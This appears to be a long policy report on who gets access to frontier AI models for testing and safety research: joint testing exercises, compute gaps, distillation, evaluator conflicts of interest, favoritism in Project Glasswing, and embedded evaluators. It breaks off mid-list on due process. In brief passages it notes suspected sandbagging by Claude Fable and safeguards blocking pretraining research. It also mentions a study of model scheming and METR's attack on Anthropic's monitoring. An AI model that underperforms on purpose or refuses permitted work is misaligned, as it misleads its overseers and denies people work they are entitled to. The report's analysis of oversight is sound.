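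The second, in February 2025, included a test of whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts through two models with downloadable weights. Singapore also wrote the instructions for scoring the answers. Kenya's institute reviewed the answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis for that language.

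Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools agents needed for them. But Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring guides. The United Kingdom led a separate part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

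Kenya thus gained some design authority between the two exercises, but there is no record of it running a model in either. The French, South Korean and Australian institutes also made substantial design contributions to the third exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because the records don't show Canada running a model either. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run tests or agreed to specialize in other work. Studies that code documents generally have this weakness, because a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's and omit roles that others played. Contracts that could settle the question are often confidential.

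The 12 African projects are also not a representative sample, since they are the ones that left good public records. The three coders reached agreement by discussion and published no measure of how often they had agreed beforehand. Kenya's two exercises appear in both the African sample and the network analysis, so the second analysis isn't an independent check on the first. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could at least establish who chose Kenya's role.

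### What Kiswahili speakers found

In the second exercise, one model's answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). The AI model scoring the answers didn't count this as a refusal. Anyone who reads Kiswahili could see the mistake, but an evaluator who relied on the automated score would have missed it. Kenya's reviewers also found the opposite problem, in which a model gave part of a set of illegal instructions before saying they were illegal.

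The two agents in the third exercise passed only 35% of the Kiswahili tests overall, with the better one passing 51% and the other 20%. Language explains only part of these low pass rates, because the same agents passed only about 60% and 24% when South Korea's institute tested them in English, though with different human reviewers. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, so not every failure was dangerous.

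The better agent complied with requests to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. Reviewers elsewhere might have caught this in a translation, but Kenyan reviewers can better judge what a local clinic would consider acceptable.

The automated scores disagreed with Kenya's human reviewers in 39.6% of the Kiswahili cases. Some of these disagreements may not be scoring errors, because people also make mistakes and some of the disputed tasks had technical faults, such as missing files. The rate is still too high for a developer to rely on automated scores alone. Automated scoring was also among the least reliable for Hindi and Telugu, although the network had no Indian member to check those results.

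Local researchers could do more with earlier access. None of the 12 African projects documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a closed model, so their findings came too late to affect release decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that countries unable to test imported AI systems depend on evidence from elsewhere, so risks in their own languages and institutions are poorly measured.

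### Infrastructure or vetting?

Some researchers consider poor infrastructure the main obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that access to computing power is the first barrier, because nobody can train a large model without it. According to the paper, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, according to *LLM Harms* (2025). *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, and that they wait six days for each round of an experiment that takes 30 minutes in the G7 countries. Free subscriptions do little to fix poor infrastructure. *Beyond Automation* (2025) makes this point about free trials in India, where users may still have unreliable broadband and old devices.

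The argument is convincing for researchers who want to train models or run large open ones, but weaker for those who want to test a closed model, which runs on the company's servers. Akter can run her scam test from a laptop if she has credits and a decent connection. The analysis in the Barcelona study needed only one consumer-grade GPU, so expensive hardware wasn't the obstacle there either. Even a researcher with a data center can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

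Vetting is only one barrier. The second joint exercise used models with downloadable weights, so Kenya didn't need a company's approval to run them. Infrastructure is probably the bigger obstacle to AI research in general, while company decisions matter more for privileged access. The available figures don't show how much each contributes. Companies could make this clearer by publishing the number of applications and awards, and the reasons for rejection, by country.

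### Possible remedies

Regional computing centers would help researchers who use open models, and small amounts of computing can be enough. Sunbird's 20 GPU-hours are 0.2% of the 10,000 available in one of the UK's small awards. But a shared center may mainly serve institutions that are already strong. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that researchers at the top tier of American research universities made up about 71% of users of US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. An African center could also end up mainly serving a few leading universities unless it reserved time for others and helped them apply.

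Pooled applications would help small universities that lack a contract or staff to handle the paperwork. According to Bacsich, Italy's association of university rectors negotiated one ChatGPT agreement for all the country's public universities, and universities in Bangladesh could try the same. Akter could also get one of OpenAI's free accounts as the collaborator of a colleague at a better-known university, but she would depend on that colleague and would lose access when the colleague's grant ended.

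Companies can also reserve places. In 2024, OpenAI set aside $1 million in credits for developers and organizations in low- and middle-income countries, enough for 1,000 grants of $1,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Academy to boost global AI development*. But in November 2026, it offered 50,000 academic grants on a first-come, first-served basis, which favors people who hear the news early and have reliable internet. To address possible concerns that reserving places lets weaker projects win, a company could combine a minimum standard with a lottery, as the UK's computing program does. Reserved places don't help anyone whose ID the system rejects, so a company would also need staff who can review failed checks.

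Adan and colleagues recommend renewable access that lasts several years and includes model internals when a study needs them. This would let Akter repeat her test when a new model comes out. A company might reasonably hesitate to commit credits to a project that could stall, but it could ask for a short annual progress report instead of a new application. Longer grants give researchers more continuity but not full independence, because the company can still withdraw the credits.

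For joint tests, they propose that every participant get direct access to computing and models, lead at least one category of tests, including the scoring, and be free to publish separately. This would address Kenya's position most directly. It would take more coordination, and results might be harder to compare if each institute used its own scoring. The second exercise would be an easy place to start, because its models are downloadable and Vij and colleagues made the test data and software public. Kenya's institute could rerun the Kiswahili tests itself if someone provided the computing.

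## Competitors and conflicts of interest

An applicant might take the developer's technology to a rival, or might have interests that bias the findings, and these problems often arise with different people. An engineer at a rival company is risky to trust with trade secrets but has good reason to look hard for flaws. A former employee who still owns shares in the developer may keep its secrets but judge its model too leniently. Developers have a strong reason to guard against copying, but much less reason to reject applicants who are biased in their favor.

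### Non-compete terms and distillation

AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers from using a model to build a rival one. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's ban on using Claude to "build a competing product or service" or to reverse-engineer the model. OpenAI describes its terms as similar to those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

These terms matter largely because of distillation, in which a rival records a model's answers to prompts and trains its own model to be more likely to give the same answers. The rival thus avoids paying for much of the research behind the original model.

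Some kinds of privileged access make distillation more efficient. Log-probabilities let the new model learn from the alternatives to each word as well as the word itself, and the raw chain of thought lets it learn from the steps that led to the answer.

Distillation can also be cheap. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000 at $15 per million tokens. That many answers would probably be enough to pass on a particular skill, though not everything the model can do. A $50,000 research grant in credits would more than cover the cost, so a company has reason to ask what grantees will do with the outputs even when they get only the public model.

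A ban on building competing products covers more than distillation. It could apply to a programmer at a rival company who uses Claude to write training code but never trains anything on Claude's answers. Inês Duarte, the hypothetical applicant who advises a start-up that trains its own models, has a milder conflict of interest. The developer could give her a separate account, forbid her to share outputs with the start-up and limit how many prompts she can send, none of which would burden her much.

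### Cutoffs of rival companies

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, but none of the reported uses was distillation.

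OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API (Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). Anthropic accepted part of this argument and promised that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

That exception is sensible but hard to apply. A comparison of how two models answer questions about self-harm is a safety evaluation, but OpenAI can also use the results to improve its own model. The body granting access can't distinguish the two uses by looking at the prompts.

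A company can also lose access because of who buys it. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, after news emerged that OpenAI would buy it. The sale later fell through. OpenAI took a similar step against Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought its maker for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters.

On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's contract. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would withhold new models, including Astra, in the meantime.

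OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, but didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any terms. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk acquired it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) describes xAI's violation as the use of OpenAI's model outputs, so distillation was probably one of OpenAI's concerns.

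A record of broken contracts is a fair reason to refuse a customer. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning model access into "a competitive instrument". Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced OpenAI's decision. IDC also notes that developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API keys. The models' answers would still appear in Cursor's software, so the cutoff may prevent less copying than expected.

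Hart reports that Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models made up only 5% of the company's AI traffic, so Cursor could absorb losing them. A small research group whose sponsor merged with a rival developer might have no good alternative.

### Safety research that resembles a rival's work

Safety researchers do much of the same technical work as a developer's competitors. For example, they train small models to study how bad behavior arises, and may train a monitor on a larger model's outputs. A ban on competing products leaves it unclear whether such a monitor competes with the developer's own.

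Claude Fable's safeguards, which limit some requests about AI research, raise a similar problem. In the July 2026 comments on Nardo's post about model access, the researcher who had given up on using Fable for small experiments reported that it blocked anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The researcher suspected that the blocks had more to do with competition than safety, and worried that Fable might also be giving deliberately poor help without refusing. Another participant tried to trigger the safeguards on purpose and succeeded only when the model wrote about spiking neural networks, which imitate brain cells, though that may have been the biology filter. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell what the safeguards covered.

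A METR employee wrote in the same discussion that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure AI research and development. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of research tasks, but its safeguards block half the tasks at random. METR would measure 30%, which is accurate for the public product but understates what the developer's own staff can do with the model. Apollo Research had no exemption from the safeguards at the time.

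The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this. It calls for evaluation teams to get, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. But this provision covers only evaluation, not other safety research.

One participant argued that companies already have to guard against dishonest employees, so they could give similar access to a smaller number of outsiders without adding much risk. This argument is persuasive if the outsiders work on the company's systems under its monitoring. It is weaker for organizations that work with several developers at once, since they could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. METR, which has worked with five large AI developers, tries to prevent this. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may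 know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

There has been some progress since July. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, 2026, as a partnership with the developer. But Opus is a different model from Fable, so this doesn't show that METR can now use Fable without the AI research safeguards. There still appears to be no public program for such exemptions. One could admit researchers by project, cap the number of outputs they can collect, and forbid them to train general-purpose models on those outputs.

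### Interests that can bias findings

The most obvious conflict is payment by the developer. A bonus for a favorable result would be the worst version, but even a flat fee can influence an evaluator who wants repeat business. Suppose a contract is worth $200,000 and a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points less likely to renew it. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $40,000 in future business.

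An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a direct financial interest in the findings, because a damaging report could lower the share price. Owning shares in a rival can bias an evaluator against the developer. Former employees may feel loyal to old colleagues or hold a grudge, and may have to assess systems they helped build.

Shared funders are harder to notice. Some employees of AI companies have pledged shares to charity, and a nonprofit that hopes to receive these gifts benefits when the company does well. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity to charities acknowledged that money tied to the company's success was still a source of bias.

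The hope of future access affects nearly everyone who studies closed models. Adan and colleagues draw on work by the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that dependence on industry resources pressures researchers even when nobody censors them. They may avoid a finding because they fear losing access. Social ties can add to this pressure.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes some of these compromises. METR said it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR also disclosed that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what future assessors and the public should be told. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers still can't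 know which comparisons they missed.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own rules

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations of AI. Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates version 1 to December 4, 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, it sets minimum conditions in four areas:

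- **Access.** Evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and should ideally see its internals.
- **Resources.** They need enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Methodological transparency.** They explain how they did the work.

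These conditions protect evaluators from a developer's control, but they don't require evaluators to have no interests of their own. An evaluator who owned shares in the developer could have plenty of time and complete freedom and still be biased. Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. If a developer gives a critic no access, there is therefore no evaluation that could fail the standard.

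Separate rules must cover the evaluator's own interests. SoftwareSeni's *The evaluation trust paradox and independent AI safety verification* attributes three such rules to METR: the evaluator's pay must not depend on results, the developer must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations that a frontier company's employees make or direct. However, the companies it evaluates give it a significant amount of free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This access saves METR money, and a company could withdraw it. METR discloses the arrangement and promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove from an assessment.

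Apollo Research takes payment from developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price for their work, as in more established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and won't take other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organization must stay out of its evaluation.

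METR doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it has to keep persuading donors to support it. Apollo has steadier income but needs developers to keep hiring it. Both still need developers to give them access, and METR accepted OpenAI's right to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol post even though OpenAI wasn't paying for the work. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, under the heading "Note on independence", so readers could at least take it into account.

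### Exclusion or disclosure

Universities have long separated tolerable conflicts of interest from intolerable ones. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* says that a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, and that researchers must eliminate some conflicts but can often manage others, starting with full and prompt disclosure. The Digital Services Act is stricter, because disclosing a relevant commercial interest doesn't make an applicant eligible.

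The table applies MIT's approach to AI evaluation. The recommendations are judgments based on how strong each incentive is and how easy it is to remove.

| Interest | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Exclude the evaluator unless the contract changes |
| Shares in the developer or a close rival | Exclude the person until they sell the shares |
| Current job at the developer or a close rival | Exclude the person from any evaluation described as independent |
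| Former job at the developer | Disclose it, and keep the person from judging their own past work |
| Flat fee or free model use | Disclose it, and protect the right to publish in the contract |
| Shared funder | Disclose it |
| Hope of future access | Disclose the dependence, and agree in advance how access can end |

Disclosure is easy but has limits. RUSI (2026), for example, discloses Google's support for its report on outside access. A reader who knows this can check whether the recommendations suit Google, but can't calculate how much to discount them. When someone has a strong incentive, such as a large shareholding, removing that person is more reliable than disclosing the incentive.

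Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would go too far. It would rule out both Apollo, which takes fees from developers, and METR, which takes free tokens from them. Suppose 100 people can competently evaluate a model's internals. Of these, 30% used to work for the developer, 20% own relevant shares, 50% belong to a group that gets free model use, and 40% share a funder with the developer. If these conflicts were independent, only about 17 people would have none. The number would be higher if the same people tended to have several conflicts, as they probably do. But some of the people without these conflicts would be busy, and others might work for rivals.

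Changing who pays could reduce conflicts of interest without excluding anyone. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a fund, to be started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company's approval. The companies would still share an interest in avoiding findings that embarrassed the whole industry, so people outside it should choose the evaluators. Each developer would also still control access to its own models, unless contributors to the fund had to admit the evaluators it paid for.

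## Favoritism and insider networks

An evaluator's ties to a company can bias its findings, and ties can also affect who gets access. The risk of favoritism is greatest when the body granting access invites people or picks them at its own discretion, because outsiders can't compare the people it chose with those it passed over. In 2026, companies and officials granted some of the most valuable access this way.

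### What would count as favoritism

Favoritism means treating people of equal merit and risk differently because of their ties to the person deciding. A tie could be a friendship, a former job, a shared funder or a business deal. A company that gives a security model to the maker of a popular web browser before the maker of an obscure game isn't showing favoritism, even if its staff know the browser team well, because far more people depend on the browser.

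Personal ties complicate the test because they can also be evidence about an applicant. Suppose Inês Duarte, the invented applicant, once worked with an engineer at the AI company who knows she is careful with secrets. The company then has a good reason to consider her a lower risk than a stranger. Preferring her becomes favoritism if the stranger offers equally good evidence, such as references from three hospitals, and the company ignores it.

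Acceptance rates alone are little proof of favoritism. Suppose 100 applicants have ties to the company and 80 of them are strong, while 1,000 have no ties and 100 of them are strong. If the company accepts 70% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones, regardless of ties, it will accept 57% of the first group and 11.5% of the second, about a fivefold gap without any favoritism.

A fair comparison includes only applicants of similar merit and risk, and it needs many of them. If the company accepted 45% of strong applicants with ties to it and 30% of equally strong applicants without ties, a researcher would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A program that picks four evaluators is too small for this test, so a researcher would need a record of the reasons for its decisions.

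### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that selected organizations would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. It named 11 outside partners: the technology giants Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organization if divided equally.

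By the time of the announcement, many partners had been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had chosen them before the public knew access was available. The announcement gave only open-source maintainers a way to apply.

Anthropic chose these organizations on the grounds that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. It argued in a later update that fixing one widely used program protects everyone who relies on it. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

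On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements first. It also stated its criterion more precisely, saying that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic and that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group added organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had few members in the first group.

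Anthropic declined to name the groups it added, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. The list may be incomplete, but all the countries on it are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

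The criterion left out almost everyone whose own software isn't critical, including small security firms, most academics and AI safety groups. Anthropic promised to prioritize safety testers in a later expansion. The early choices also had lasting effects. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into Specialized Access, its top cybersecurity tier, while new applicants have to pass the joint review with the US government. Cutting off existing members would have interrupted repairs, but an equally important company that missed the first two rounds now faces a harder test.

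Some partners have ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, and ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's primary cloud computing backer. But any sensible list of companies with critical software would include these three, so their inclusion as partners is not evidence of favoritism.

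Marginal cases would be more revealing, but outsiders can't check them without the names. They can't see, for example, whether a mid-sized supplier that was already a big Claude customer got in while another with equally important software didn't. They also can't tell why Anthropic admitted partners below the 100 million mark, or how it made the estimates. Secrecy may have a security benefit, because a published list could show attackers whose flaws are about to come to light. Anthropic could keep that benefit and still have the list checked by showing it to an outside auditor.

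### The kingmaker criticism

By June, Axios was calling Anthropic and OpenAI the kingmakers of cybersecurity, because security companies now compete partly on which models they can use. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while rivals without it had to use weaker models. Axios also reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying favors applicants who know whom to contact, although Axios didn't report that it had changed any particular decision. Selective access also lets a company make money from a model that it considers too dangerous for general release.

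Anthropic didn't present Glasswing as permanent. It expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need such abilities, and suggested that an independent body combining private and public organizations might be best placed to continue the work. Anthropic restricted the model because the safeguards weren't strong enough for a general release. That justifies a short list of participants, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should choose them.

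OpenAI presented its own program as verification rather than selection. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks.

In practice OpenAI also chose who got access, at first limiting its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It later considered how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a judgment about importance much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's approach still leaves less room for favoritism, because a company that admits thousands of people is less likely to keep out a qualified stranger. It probably also accepts more people it should reject.

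Neither approach avoids value judgments. An American company may think first of the firms whose software its customers use, while someone in a small country might consider their government's cybersecurity agency the most important defender. The company could choose those firms without knowing anyone who works there, so this is a bias in the criterion and not favoritism. It needs a different remedy, which is to let people outside the company help set the criterion.

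### Government approval of customers

US officials began approving individual customers in June 2026. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" that the Trump administration had approved. ABC News reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI hadn't named any of them. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" and expected a wider release within weeks. The report doesn't establish whether officials chose the customers or approved names that OpenAI had proposed.

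Two days earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Anthropic was also negotiating with officials but had worse relations with them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and the June export order had kept its newest models offline for two weeks.

The government's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of favoritism because the two cases differed. Anthropic's model was already public when officials received a report that its safeguards could fail, whereas OpenAI agreed in advance to a limited release. The approval of the 20 customers gives stronger grounds for complaint, since the government published neither its criteria nor its reasons for approving them.

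The government's role reportedly grew in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC story that the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. CNBC based the story on two unnamed people. One of CNBC's sources said that the White House would decide which companies could use new models through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary.

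Both accounts could be true if companies submit their lists voluntarily but expect trouble if they don't. The government helps review Specialized Access, so it has a say in that program, but this doesn't confirm that Gold Eagle controls every list.

Officials have some advantages in deciding who gets access, because they can see classified intelligence about threats and don't profit from selling the model. But they can have political ties instead of commercial ones, and a company that is denied access has little basis for an appeal when the criteria are secret.

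### Early models and personal contacts

In AI safety research, access has often depended on knowing the right person. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a few safety researchers use the model, five to ten according to a later online discussion. One of them recalled in that discussion that OpenAI hadn't advertised the program and had made participants sign an agreement to keep its existence secret.

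OpenAI seems to have been more relaxed about access to the GPT-4 base model, a version trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. In a July 2026 online discussion, one participant recalled that OpenAI had handed it out liberally and that outsiders could get a key by sending a Slack message. Most outsiders didn't want it because the finished model was much more useful.

These are personal recollections, and the second was explicitly given from memory. If it is accurate, OpenAI may never have refused a qualified stranger. But a stranger had to know that the model was available and have a way to message the right employee, so equally good researchers had different chances of getting access depending on whom they knew. This fits the definition of favoritism better than anything in Glasswing's public record. It may have been innocent, since few companies would build an application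 process for a model that hardly anyone wanted.

Anthropic has also made individual arrangements. A researcher at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, became an Anthropic contractor to get employee-level model access for a study of whether a model would scheme against its developers. The researcher asked for as little pay as possible and received no equity. The arrangement let an outsider run better experiments, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic would have offered it to someone its staff had never heard of.

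### Embedded evaluators

The same few organizations also do much of the outside evaluation. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring. In early 2026 METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot study.

METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic's work have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They saw only Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms on October 15, giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment,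 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so how Anthropic chose METR matters more.

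In November OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research says its pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Goodfire studies the insides of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but probably few other candidates were as close to OpenAI.

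Even these chosen groups have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

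### The case against the insiders

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the harshest version of the accusation. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research center with staff from some of those companies. It argues that METR could not meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

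Gyges also describes METR's indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Under an earlier name, Coefficient funded the organization from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient. METR recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient tacitly meant the RAND money for METR, but admits having no proof.

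These ties are a good reason to worry about METR's independence, and they make it more plausible that Anthropic would think of METR first. They don't establish favoritism, because Gyges doesn't identify an equally capable group that Anthropic turned down.

The simplest innocent explanation is that few groups can do the work. METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who cites METR's statements to the press, and Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to bring it in within about a month of each other. If many groups were equally good, one might expect the two companies to have chosen different ones. But the companies are partly responsible for the shortage, because evaluators learn the job by getting access. In an older online exchange, someone from METR argued that companies' willingness to share access was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise.

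New evaluators also cost money and add risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, including one failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information leaked. It called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A company that knows METR can judge whether its fixes were good enough more easily than it could judge a newcomer's. A fair test of favoritism would be whether the company would also accept a newcomer with two near-misses and the same fixes.

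Past work is probably the best reason to choose the same people again. A group that has already kept secrets and found real problems offers stronger evidence than a proposal that promises to. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, found several new vulnerabilities. But choosing by past work also rewards early luck. If two groups are equally good and a company happens to try one first, that group will have the better record every time after that.

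An evaluator from outside the safety community can still have ties to the company it evaluates. In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better than paying Accenture directly, but said neither existed yet. The arrangement is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's October statement that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent.

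On this evidence, the safety research network has clearly affected who gets considered. It is unknown whether companies have passed over equally good outsiders, and scarcity and past work could explain most of the choices made so far.

### Records that would settle it

The table sets out what the public can learn about some of these decisions and about two public programs.

| Access | Numbers | Criteria | Recipients |
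|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR computing time | More than 600 requests and 350 approvals by April 2025 | Published | Project titles and abstracts |
| EU vetted researchers | 49 applications by May 2026 | Set out in law | Summaries of approved requests |
| Project Glasswing | About 200 members, no count of requests | Published in general terms | 11 outside partners named at launch |
| First GPT-5.6 customers | About 20, no count of requests | None found | None named at launch |
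| Embedded evaluators | No count of candidates | General standards from Anthropic | Named |

Even the public programs don't report how applicants with ties to staff fared against those without. To allow that comparison, a program would have to ask all applicants about past jobs, shared funders and close relationships with its staff, then publish acceptance rates for each group at each level of merit. Reviewers may also score their friends generously, so outsiders should rescore a sample of applications, including rejected ones, with the names removed.

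For small programs, recusal records would be more useful. These show which staff stepped aside from a decision because they knew a candidate. None of the bodies in the table appears to publish them. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessments, and has published the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. Both help readers judge an evaluator's work, but neither shows who else OpenAI considered.

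A company that invites researchers instead of taking applications has no list of rejected applicants to publish. It could still record which organizations it considered but didn't invite, and why, and let an outside auditor read the file. It could also reserve one place in each round for a group it has never worked with and give that group limited access at first, so that a newcomer that did well would have a track record.

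## Revocation, appeals and due process

Researchers who pass every check can still have their access revoked later. Revocation often harms a researcher more than an initial refusal would have, because by then they may have built a project around the model. A doctoral student who loses access halfway through a study may be unable to finish the experiments or repeat the earlier ones.

Due process is the principle that a body with power over people should follow a fair procedure when it takes something away from them. For a decision to revoke access, it has five main elements:

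- notice that access is ending or has just ended
- reasons specific enough for the researcher to respond to
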